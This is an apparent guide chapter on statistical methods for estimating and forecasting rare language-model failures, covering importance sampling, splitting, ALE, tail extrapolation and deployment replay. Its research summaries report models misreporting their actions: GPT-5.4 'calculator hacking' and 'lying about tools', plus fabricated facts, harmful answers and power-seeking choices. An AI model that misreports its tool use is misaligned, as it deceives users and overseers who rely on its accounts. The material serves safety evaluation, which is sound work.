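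| Logistic regression with Firth's method | Failures at several values of the covariate | Log-odds follow the chosen line | Observed counts in a thin bin are far from the fitted line |

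## Sampling methods for failures too rare to count directly

An evaluator who counts failures directly needs about 300,000 trials to have a good chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses. Physicists and engineers often avoid running so many trials by sampling in a way that makes the rare event common, then correcting for the change. Several groups have adapted these methods to language models, and some now estimate rates near 1 in 100,000 from about 1,000 graded responses. The accuracy of such an estimate depends largely on whether the sampled failures resemble those of the unaltered system.

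### Importance sampling

Suppose a model leaks a password in one of every 10,000 responses to a fixed prompt. An evaluator makes an altered copy that leaks it half the time, draws 1,000 responses from the copy, and finds 510 leaks. Leaks are 5,000 times as common in the copy, so each one counts as 1/5,000 of a leak, or 0.0002. The estimated leak rate for the original model is 510 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 0.0102%, which is close to the true 0.01%. Statisticians call this method importance sampling and call the altered copy the proposal model. The relative standard error is about 3%, and direct counting would need ten million responses to match it.

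This example is circular, because the evaluator had to know the true leak rate to calculate the weight. With a real language model, the evaluator can calculate the probability of any particular response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but can't add up the probabilities of all the responses that fail. Each sampled response therefore gets its own weight, and the estimate from n responses is

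(1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if response xᵢ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and p and q are its probabilities under the original and proposal models. The average of this estimate over repeated evaluations is the true rate, provided the proposal model can produce every failure that the original can.

### Why an unbiased estimate is usually too low

Now suppose the model leaks the password in two ways. It prints the password in one response in 20,000 and hides it in a link equally often, so the total rate is still 0.01%. The altered copy prints the password half the time but hides it in a link only once in 10,000 responses. Each printed password has a weight of 0.0001, and each link has a weight of 0.5.

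In 90% of evaluations, the 1,000 responses from the copy include no link, and the estimate is about 0.005%, half the true rate. In most of the others, exactly one link appears, and the estimate is about 0.055%. The average estimate across evaluations still equals the true rate.

Nothing in the sample shows that the low results are wrong. Every failure has the same weight, and the 95% interval is narrow, from 0.0047% to 0.0053%. If the sample contains no failures, the rule of three limits only the copy's failure rate, and the original model could have a higher rate because it fails in ways that the copy does not.

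Reichherzer and colleagues tested how far they could alter a model before importance sampling became unreliable. For one failure, a single response accounted for 99.1% of the estimate. When they altered the model further and drew a new batch of 1,024 responses, that response did not appear and the estimate was 283 times too low. Across all 35 failure rates in the same test, the median error was only a factor of 1.33.

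One safeguard against extreme weights is to draw responses from several differently altered models, or to draw some from the original, and calculate the weights from the whole mixture. If a tenth of the responses come from the original model, no weight can exceed 10. The hidden links would still be rare in the sample, however.

Dorman and colleagues combine several sampling distributions in this way without altering the model. Their program cuts a completion at some point, generates a new ending, and accepts the result with a probability that favours unusual scores. Successive completions share text, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ones. They demonstrated the method by estimating how often their small story-writing model produces text that is hard to read.

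### Harmful answers to fixed requests

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate a query's elicitation probability. Their proposal models are altered copies of the tested model that refuse less often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful responses, but those responses are less typical of the original model and their importance weights vary more. They choose the strength of the alteration by running a pilot on 10% of the requests.

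The number of samples can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on the 313 harmful requests when each model gave one greedy response per request. Under repeated random sampling, Llama answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen at first, but more after 1,000 samples per request.

With importance sampling, 1,000 responses per request generally gave estimates close to those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report an overall saving of 10 to 20 times and say that 500 samples can be enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

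The evidence is weaker for failures this rare than for more common ones. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 responses contains one failure on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison leaves out requests with a direct count of zero, which would be about 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 73% for Phi-4. Without those requests, the direct counts are too high on average, by a factor of about 1.6 at a true rate of 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 100,000, every remaining count is at least ten times too high, so even a perfect importance-sampling estimate would look too low.

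The method also worked on 20 leading questions that might elicit flattery and 20 that might elicit invented facts. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

An estimate for one wording of a request may not apply to another. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the paraphrase most likely to produce one. Some estimates for the original wordings were as low as 5 in a trillion, which no practical amount of direct sampling could check.

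### Splitting a rare event into steps

Multilevel splitting replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones. If a severe outcome has a score above c₃, and c₁ and c₂ are lower thresholds, then

P(score > c₃) = P(score > c₁) × P(score > c₂, given > c₁) × P(score > c₃, given > c₂).

If an outcome's probability is the product of three factors of 10% each, the outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000, but the evaluator only has to estimate probabilities of 10%.

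Eshra and colleagues apply this in RareTrap, which looks for prompts that make a model generate far too much text. They tested how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, produces at least 20,000 tokens. RareTrap makes each prompt from 200 random numbers, which it converts into 40 tokens. The run proceeded as follows:

1. RareTrap sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest 10% of responses had at least 878 tokens.
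2. It made small random changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts, keeping a change only if the new response still had at least 878 tokens. After 900 more queries it had a set of 1,000 long responses, and the longest 10% of these had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. It repeated the process from 1,719 tokens and reached a threshold of 8,118.
4. In the last set, where every response had at least 8,118 tokens, about 33.5% reached 20,000.

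The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.034%, from 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would find 1.2 such responses on average. If the trials in each set were independent, the relative standard error would be about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 queries to match that precision. The actual error is probably larger, because each new set is built from only 100 prompts.

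If at least 10% of the first 200 responses cross the threshold, RareTrap stops and reports the direct count. The abstract's figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" applies only to these runs, which made up 16 of the 40 tests on open models. Runs that needed splitting took 1,900 to 3,700 queries.

The resulting rates depend heavily on the prompt generator, which uses the vocabulary of a second language model. For Nvidia's Nemotron-9B, switching the second model changed the rate of very long responses from 54.5% to 0.93%. Both figures are valid because they describe different sets of prompts.

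For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the rate was 1.3%, about 39 times the rate for Claude. This difference can't be attributed to the models alone, because the reasoning settings were not equivalent and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. Eshra and colleagues also used the providers' default random sampling for these two models instead of greedy decoding, so the rates include variation between responses to the same prompt.

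In four tests on open models, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities tested. Tied scores also cause error. If many responses have the same length, so that 15% reach a threshold but the formula counts them as 10%, the estimate is a third too low.

Splitting also needs a graded score. Like a tail model, it can fail when the worst outcomes have a different cause from milder ones. In that case, selecting for the milder outcomes will not lead to the worst ones, so a run will usually miss them.

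### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

To compare methods like these, researchers must decide how much worse it is to underestimate a danger than to overestimate it. Parulekar and Liu (2026) show in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this decision can change which method looks best.

One splitting method estimates the probability of a narrow kind of rare event, in which a random input makes a small model choose one particular token as its next output. It works on the model's activations, the internal numbers from which the model calculates token probabilities. It moves step by step towards activations that make the target token more likely, using gradients to stay close to typical ones. Three methods from earlier work by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton served as comparisons. Two of these use importance sampling over input text and often find no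 input that triggers the token, so their estimates are zero. The third recombines parts of observed activations as if they were independent and tends to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest tokens.

Scoring rules penalize these errors very differently. The table gives the penalties for three wrong estimates when the true rate is one in a million. Squared error is measured relative to the true rate.

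| Scoring rule | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Squared error of the natural logarithm | 5.3 | 5.3 | infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 1.4 | 6.7 | infinite |
| Shifted power, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | about 1,100 |
| Shifted power, α = 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 | about 3 million |

Squared error is a poor choice for safety work, because a method that always returns zero beats one that is ten times too high. The logarithmic and Itakura–Saito rules avoid this but can't give a finite average to any method that ever returns zero. Parulekar and Liu's shifted-power rule can. For a true rate q and an estimate p, its penalty is

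q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at zero. Values of α above 1.5 penalise underestimates more than overestimates, and lower values do the opposite.

The new splitting method beat the third older method on all three models tested when over- and underestimates counted equally on the logarithmic scale. With the shifted-power rule at α = 1.5, it won on two models and roughly tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, the older method won because it mostly overestimated. An evaluator screening for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the older method, while one deciding how to divide a limited auditing budget might not.

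These scoring rules require a known true rate, so they are useful for testing methods but not for grading an estimate in an actual evaluation. Even the reference rates here are uncertain, because they come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times.

The tests covered rates from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, but only in models with one, two or four layers. The new method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and some of its samples may not correspond to any real input. Parulekar and Liu attribute some of the method's large underestimates to a poor fit in the tails of that distribution.

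### Extrapolating from an altered model

Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), published by Reichherzer and colleagues in October 2026, estimates how often a model fails before and after safety fine-tuning. It reverses the change that fine-tuning made and continues past the original model until failures are common. It then measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back to the original and fine-tuned models.

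On ALE's scale, the fine-tuned model is at −1, the original is at 0, and higher numbers are farther from the fine-tuned model. In the token-checking example, a sample of 1,024 responses at 4.5 contained 124 failures, a rate of 12.1%. ALE assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly between that point and the models of interest. If each step multiplied the rate by five, the original model would fail at a rate of 0.121 / 5^4.5, or about 1 in 11,500, and the fine-tuned model at a fifth of that. These estimates are sensitive to the slope, and multiplying by six per step instead would lower the fine-tuned model's estimate by a factor of 2.7.

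ALE estimates the slope from the same 1,024 responses. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, and token probabilities show how each response's probability changes as the model moves along the scale. The average proportional change among the sampled failures estimates the proportional change in the failure rate. With the same number of labelled responses, the median error was a factor of 1.35 for ALE, compared with 2.11 for a line fitted to failure rates at four points.

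The sample must come from a point where failures are common but not almost certain. The curve flattens near certainty, so extrapolating from there gives estimates that are too high. ALE finds a suitable point by measuring how far the altered models' outputs have moved from the original's, which requires extra responses but no labels. When the sample came from one unit further along the scale, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts.

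In 37 of 41 cases, ALE's estimate of the failure rate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Each estimate used a batch of 1,024 labelled responses, and some batches served two estimates. Direct counting with 1,024 responses would often have found no failures. But the 41 cases include only failures that appeared at least five times in direct sampling, so the results don't show how ALE performs on rarer ones. All the tests used short pieces of code from one model, Qwen3-8B.

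Reichherzer and colleagues also calculated importance-sampling estimates from the same responses. These were more accurate when the altered model produced nearly all the kinds of failure seen in the target, but could be far too low when it did not. In one coding task, extrapolation gave 1.3 times the direct count, while importance sampling gave about 1/75 of it.

Extrapolation can also miss a change in the kind of failure. In the file-conversion task, fine-tuning taught the model to use a safe loading function. All 13 failures in the direct counts after eight and nine training steps used that function but mishandled an error. At eight steps, none of the failing programs appeared among the altered model's failures. ALE's estimate was still close, at 0.86 times the count, but at nine steps it was about eight times too low. The close estimate at eight steps may therefore be partly luck, especially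 since the direct count there was only five.

### Redirecting effort during generation

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They pause generation at intervals, sort the partial responses into groups, and continue more of the responses that seem likely to end in failure.

Suppose 100 partial responses each have a weight of 0.01, and five look promising. The program replaces them with 50 copies drawn from the five promising responses and 50 drawn from the other 95. Each promising copy has a weight of 0.05/50, or 0.001, and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.95/50, or 0.019. If two of the promising copies end in failure and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 0.2%.

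Since each group keeps its total weight, the estimate is unbiased no matter how the program forms the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it unreliable. In a test on a small story-writing model, the rate of toxic stories was 1.24 in 100,000 in a direct count of about a million samples. With random groups, 91.2% of runs gave an estimate of zero, but a few very large estimates raised the average to 2.14 in 100,000, well above the direct count.

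Grouping by the model's internal activations early on, and by a toxicity score later, reduced the share of zeros to between 3% and 9%. The best version's estimates averaged 1% above the direct count, but their standard deviation between runs was larger than the rate itself. With 40 runs, the standard error of the average is more than a quarter of the true rate, so the 1% error is partly luck. The most efficient version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was less efficient than direct sampling.

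Liu and colleagues also tested the method on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, where its estimates were closer to the direct counts than those from Angell and colleagues' method in all three categories reported. In two of these categories, harmful answers made up 2.6% and 3.8% of responses, which is common enough that counting failures directly with the same 1,024-response budget would have been about as precise as weighted ensemble sampling, or more precise. Weighted ensemble sampling had a clearer advantage for illegal goods, where the rate was 0.25%.

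An evaluator can also reuse the samples if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story, weighted ensemble estimates from the old samples stayed within about 14% of the direct count. Under the broadest definition, the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low, because its proposal model targeted the old definition.

### What an outside evaluator can use

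| Method | Access needed | Source of variation | Checked against direct counts | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | Responses to one fixed query | Queries with at least one failure in 10,000 responses | Usually too low if the proposal misses a kind of failure |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Ordinary queries and a graded score | Artificial prompts, plus responses when sampling is random | Four tests on open models | Too low if scores tie or severe failures have no milder precursors |
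| Activation splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Internal activations | Random inputs to a small model | Rates from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | Varies between tokens, with some large underestimates |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | Responses to fixed prompts | Rates down to about 1 in 100,000 on one model | Too high near certainty; either way if the trend bends |
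| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Partial responses, and activations for the best version | Responses to one fixed prompt | Rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 4% | Usually too low if the groups are poor |

For a commercial model available only through an API, RareTrap is the one method here that an outside evaluator can run with ordinary queries. Weighted ensemble sampling is possible if the API can continue a partial response, but without activations the evaluator would have to group by score, which is less reliable. For a model with published weights, the evaluator could also use importance sampling or activation splitting, although activation splitting remains untested on large models. ALE also requires the weights from before fine-tuning, which developers do not always publish. When the evaluator lacks the access a method needs, the developer would have to run the method or grant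 special access.

Before relying on one of these methods, an evaluator can try it on a more common failure and compare the result with a direct count. Agreement is good evidence that the method works for the rare failure only if both failures arise in the same way. The evaluator should therefore read the failures in the sample as well as count them.

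## Forecasting failures in deployment from a small evaluation

A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries before releasing it to users who will send a million. Even if the developer knows exactly how often the model fails on each tested query, users will probably send some queries that are riskier than any in the test. Researchers have tried to forecast failures in deployment either by extrapolating from the riskiest test queries or by running the new model on a large sample of real past conversations.

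### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on elicitation probabilities, which can differ widely between queries even when one response to each shows no failures. The highest of these probabilities contain information about how risk grows with the number of queries. The procedure, called the Gumbel-tail method, has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
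2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of 0.1% becomes −1.93, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37.
3. Pair each of the ten highest scores with its survival share S, the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, by least squares.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert that score back into a probability.

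The double logarithm maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto all real numbers, so the extended line cannot give a forecast above 100%.

For step 4, let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. Its survival share is 1/n, so −ln n = aQ + b, and therefore

Q = −(ln n + b)/a.

The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q)), where Q = −(ln n + b)/a. The paper prints Q as −(ln n − b)/a, which does not follow from the line above it. Its appendix supports the corrected sign. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the appendix derives a = −1/β and b = μ/β, which gives Q = μ + β ln n.

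Assuming a straight line is equivalent to modelling the scores with a generalised Pareto distribution whose shape is fixed at zero. Extreme value theory allows two other kinds of tail. Jones and colleagues justify their choice by analogy with training, where a language model's loss falls predictably with more computation. They argue that searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends mainly on how well it forecasts.

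### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1%, the tenth-riskiest has one of 0.1%, and the ten scores lie exactly on a line. The value of −ln p is 6.91 for the tenth query and 4.61 for the first, so a tenfold fall in the survival share multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. The line has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58, and extending it gives these forecasts:

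| Queries in deployment | −ln p | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% |

With the printed sign, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 99% instead of 13%. The experiments are very unlikely to have used the printed sign, because Jones and colleagues report average absolute errors below 0.02 for this kind of forecast.

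The forecast is sensitive to the riskiest query. If its probability were 2% instead of 1% and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 13% to 25%. Even if the probabilities were exact, a different set of 1,000 queries would give a different line. A slope estimated from ten points has a standard error of at least a third of its value, and an error of that size would change the forecast from 13% to 7% or 21%, depending on its direction. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and leave uncertainty estimates to later work.

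### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would respond with one particular harmful sentence, using the model's token probabilities instead of repeated sampling. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

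The log-normal forecast, used for comparison, fits a normal distribution to all the scores, while the method fits a line to the top ten. The table gives errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Measure | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts of the highest probability that were too low | 34% | 72% |
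| Mean error, share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Mean error, chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method did better on every measure, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

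Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the mean error from 2.0 to 1.3 but barely changed the log-normal error. With only 100 queries, the ten riskiest are the top tenth, which may not behave like the far tail. The log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, so adding more of them does little to correct its tail.

The method's tendency to overestimate is stronger than it appears from the 34%. The method forecasts a threshold probability that, on average, one query in n exceeds. The riskiest of n queries exceeds this threshold 63% of the time, so a perfect forecast would be too low that often. Overestimating is usually the safer error before a release, but Jones and colleagues found in a red-teaming application that the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they tested it only on deployments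 at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation.

The method also worked on inputs that nobody had designed to cause harm. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business might give a model, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or similar action in multiple-choice questions. The method's mean error was 0.06 on single questions, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal forecast. Neither method was clearly better when they combined results over ten questions. Answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what a model does when it can act freely.

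### When most measured probabilities are zero

Calculating the probability that a model will output one fixed sentence takes little compute, but the model can output the same information in many other wordings. To estimate the chance of any harmful answer, an evaluator usually has to sample each query repeatedly, and most queries may still show no failures.

In the worked example, the ten riskiest queries have failure probabilities between 0.1% and 1%. If the evaluator sampled 100 responses to each, on average only two or three queries would produce any failures. Those queries would have a measured rate of at least 1%, although only one of the ten truly fails that often. The rest would have a measured rate of zero and a score of minus infinity, so the evaluator couldn't include them in the fit without smoothing, which would give them all the same invented score.

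Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance. They sampled 100 responses per query, and 500 for any substance where fewer than ten queries had produced a failure.

The forecasts were good despite the small number of responses per query. Their mean error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the evaluation would remain the highest. But the forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries, and too many probabilities were zero to allow a comparison with the log-normal method.

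Sampling also makes the evaluation much larger, because collecting 500 responses to each of 1,000 queries leaves the evaluator with half a million responses to grade. The same number of responses could cover half a million different queries once each, which would measure the average failure rate directly but not the risk of the worst query. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by abandoning queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten, or by using importance sampling.

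### Forecasts for new wordings

Angell and colleagues also made forecasts from their importance-sampling estimates for paraphrases of 309 harmful requests. They put a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases into an evaluation set and used it to forecast the risk in the other 70%. If F is the share of evaluation queries whose probability is no higher than a threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is

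1 − F^n.

Angell and colleagues found that the forecasts closely matched the results at several thresholds.

This test was easier than those of Jones and colleagues. The deployment set was only slightly more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and almost every request had paraphrases in both, so the forecasts were for new wordings of familiar requests. The calculation also uses the observed shares without fitting a tail, so if no evaluation query exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. The results show that estimated query risks can be useful for forecasting, but not whether a fitted line holds beyond the riskiest observed query.

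### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation avoids assumptions about the tail by using far more inputs. Williams and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and let a new model write the next reply. The forecast failure rate is the share of these replies that fail. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the others. Automated graders looked for 20 kinds of failure, from harassment to false claims about using tools.

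Even samples this large miss very rare failures. The audit needed ten examples to discover a new kind of failure, so the preregistered threshold for discovery was about 0.003%, or one in 35,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest measurable rate for a behavior at one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

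Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The team therefore made its final forecasts without knowing the production results, but not entirely before release.

### Comparison with two simpler forecasts

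One baseline converts results on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts into production rates. Deployment simulation scored better than this baseline in 6 of the 9 categories where the conversion was possible (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmatory.

The other baseline assumes that GPT-5.4 will fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. Deployment simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

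| Behavior | GPT-5.2 rate, used as the baseline | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.4 rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A few common behaviors largely determined the average. The scoring rule penalises a forecast according to how improbable it makes the observed counts, so it penalises a large miss on a common failure much more than a similar miss on a rare one. The simulation lost more on fabricated facts alone than its final deficit, but gained almost as much on lying about tools. The team had also entered the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting this strengthened the baseline.

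Williams and colleagues emphasise the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of 11 cases. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5 times in every one of those categories. Where rates changed less, the simulation was more accurate in only 3 of 9 cases, and a developer can't know before release which group a category will fall into. The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes across all the releases studied, which is better evidence of its value because a forecast of no change can't predict a direction.

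### An unfaithful environment

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because at the true rate, the chance of seeing two or fewer cases in 100,000 independent replies is less than one in a trillion.

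To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations then matched production, so any remaining difference had to come mainly from the test environment. They attribute most of the calculator-hacking error to the environment and suspect that the main cause was the simulation's sampling software, which differed from the production software. They have since addressed that problem. If the test environment had matched production perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

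More replays in the same environment would have made the wrong estimate look more certain. If a million replays had produced 17 cases, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would have run from 1.0 to 2.7 per 100,000, far below the true rate.

A forecast can also be accurate by luck, because its errors cancel out. If the environment halves a failure rate while new kinds of conversation double it, the forecast will be exactly right. Researchers can measure the two errors separately by replaying a model's own conversations after release.

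A simulation built from real conversations can look realistic and still get a failure rate badly wrong when its tools behave differently from those in deployment, as the error in calculator hacking shows. When asked to tell real traffic from tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of traditional evaluations. This is good evidence that the replays contain few obvious signs of testing.

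Failures are harder to forecast for agents because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing, and an untested model could damage live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools in replays of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network services. When a GPT-5.4 judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time if the imitating model lacked these aids and 49.5% if it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, the failure rates found in simulation still need to be checked against real use.

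### What outside evaluators can replay

Outside evaluators usually have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would do better.

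An outside evaluator could use public conversations, such as those in WildChat, to roughly estimate how often common failures occur. But WildChat's conversations are with older versions of ChatGPT, so they may predict failures better for OpenAI's models than for other companies'. They are also ordinary chats, so they are of little use for estimating how often agents fail.

### Choosing between extrapolation and replay

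Extrapolation can forecast a failure that never appeared in the evaluation, but only if the riskiest test queries follow the same trend as the riskiest queries in use. Replay doesn't rely on such a trend, but it can't measure failures much rarer than one in its sample size. Both methods assume that future inputs resemble the ones tested. A new tool, or attackers who adapt to the new model, could break that assumption.

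An evaluator could combine the methods by estimating elicitation probabilities on replayed conversations and extrapolating from the ten highest. The inputs would be more realistic, but an environment that didn't match deployment would distort the probabilities and therefore the line fitted to them. The calculator-hacking result suggests checking the environment on common failures before extrapolating to rare ones.

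### Checking forecasts after release

Once a model is in use, the developer can run the same graders on real conversations. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 with traffic from 7 to 21 days after release. They checked whether new kinds of failure had appeared, whether each known failure had become more or less common, and how close the forecast rates were to the actual ones. According to OpenAI, the median error across releases was a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

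Comparing a forecast with the rate measured after release is a weak check for the rarest failures. If a failure occurs once in 200,000 conversations, a sample of 700,000 would contain only three or four cases on average, too few to tell whether the forecast was wrong by a factor of two. Using the same grader before and after release can also hide the grader's mistakes. If it misses half of all failures both times, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half what they should be, so people still need to review some of the labels.

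The failure rate may also change after release. In the earlier releases, failure rates typically varied more from week to week within a deployment than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during deployment. Two weeks of traffic can therefore test a forecast for those weeks, but a developer who relies on the forecast for longer should repeat the check.

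A tail forecast is harder to check because each deployment has only one riskiest query. A developer can forecast the highest elicitation probability at 10,000, 100,000 and a million queries, then compare each forecast with the observed maximum as use grows. Jones and colleagues propose monitoring this maximum during deployment and refitting the line as new queries arrive. If the observed values keep rising faster than forecast, the developer has reason to act before deployment reaches the predicted number of queries.

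Forecasts can be checked against production data only for models that developers release, so a forecast alarming enough to stop a release can't be checked this way. A record of successful forecasts will therefore come mostly from models that looked safe enough to deploy, and it may be weak evidence of how well the method works on more dangerous ones.

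## Writing the report

A report on rare failures can contain only correct numbers and still mislead if it leaves out how little testing lies behind them. In this invented example, an evaluator tests a coding agent for severe file loss, using the four ranges of task length from the earlier examples, and publishes this summary:

> The agent attempted tasks of every length. Severe failures fell to zero in the longest tasks, and the worst loss shrank from 2,300 files on the shortest tasks to 30 on the longest. At the 99.9% level, the agent loses at most 30 files on tasks over four hours. The severe failure rate on these tasks is below 0.5%, as estimated with a statistical model. Severe file loss does not occur on long tasks.

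### Rewriting the summary line by line

The first line gives a reader nothing to check. A better version would be:

> The agent attempted 624 tasks four times each, for a total of 2,496 runs. The tasks were a random sample of staff requests from June. A run is severe if the agent deleted more than 100 files outside the task's folder. Twelve runs (0.48%) were severe.

This version gives the numerator, the denominator, the unit and the source of the inputs. The unit matters because the twelve severe runs came from eight tasks, so 1.3% of tasks had at least one severe run. Without the unit, a reader could take either the share of runs or the share of tasks for the failure rate. The source matters because the rate applies only to similar requests. The report should also specify whether its bounds apply only to these 624 tasks or to the wider population. Keller and colleagues draw this distinction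 for benchmark accuracy. The bounds in this table are for the wider population.

| Task length | Tasks | Runs | Effective sample size | Severe runs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Equal-size samples of the shortest tasks with no severe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | 500 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 1.05% | – |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 100 | 400 | 200 | 2 | 0.5% | 2.35% | 26% |
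| 1 to 4 hours | 20 | 80 | 40 | 0 | none observed | 7.2% | 78% |
| Over 4 hours | 4 | 16 | 8 | 0 | none observed | 31% | 95% |

The ten severe runs in the first row came from six tasks. One task failed three times, two failed twice and three failed once, which gives an intraclass correlation of about one third. Four runs of a task therefore give about as much information as two independent runs, so the upper bounds use half the runs and half the failures. This assumes that runs of the longest tasks are equally correlated, which can't be checked because none of those four tasks had a failure. Their upper bound would be 17% if all runs were independent and 53% if every run of a task had the same result.

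With the table in place, the evaluator can replace the claim that severe failures "fell to zero":

> The agent had no severe runs in 16 attempts at four tasks longer than four hours. The severe failure rate on such tasks is below 31% with 95% confidence. Random samples of four tasks shorter than ten minutes also contain no severe run 95% of the time.

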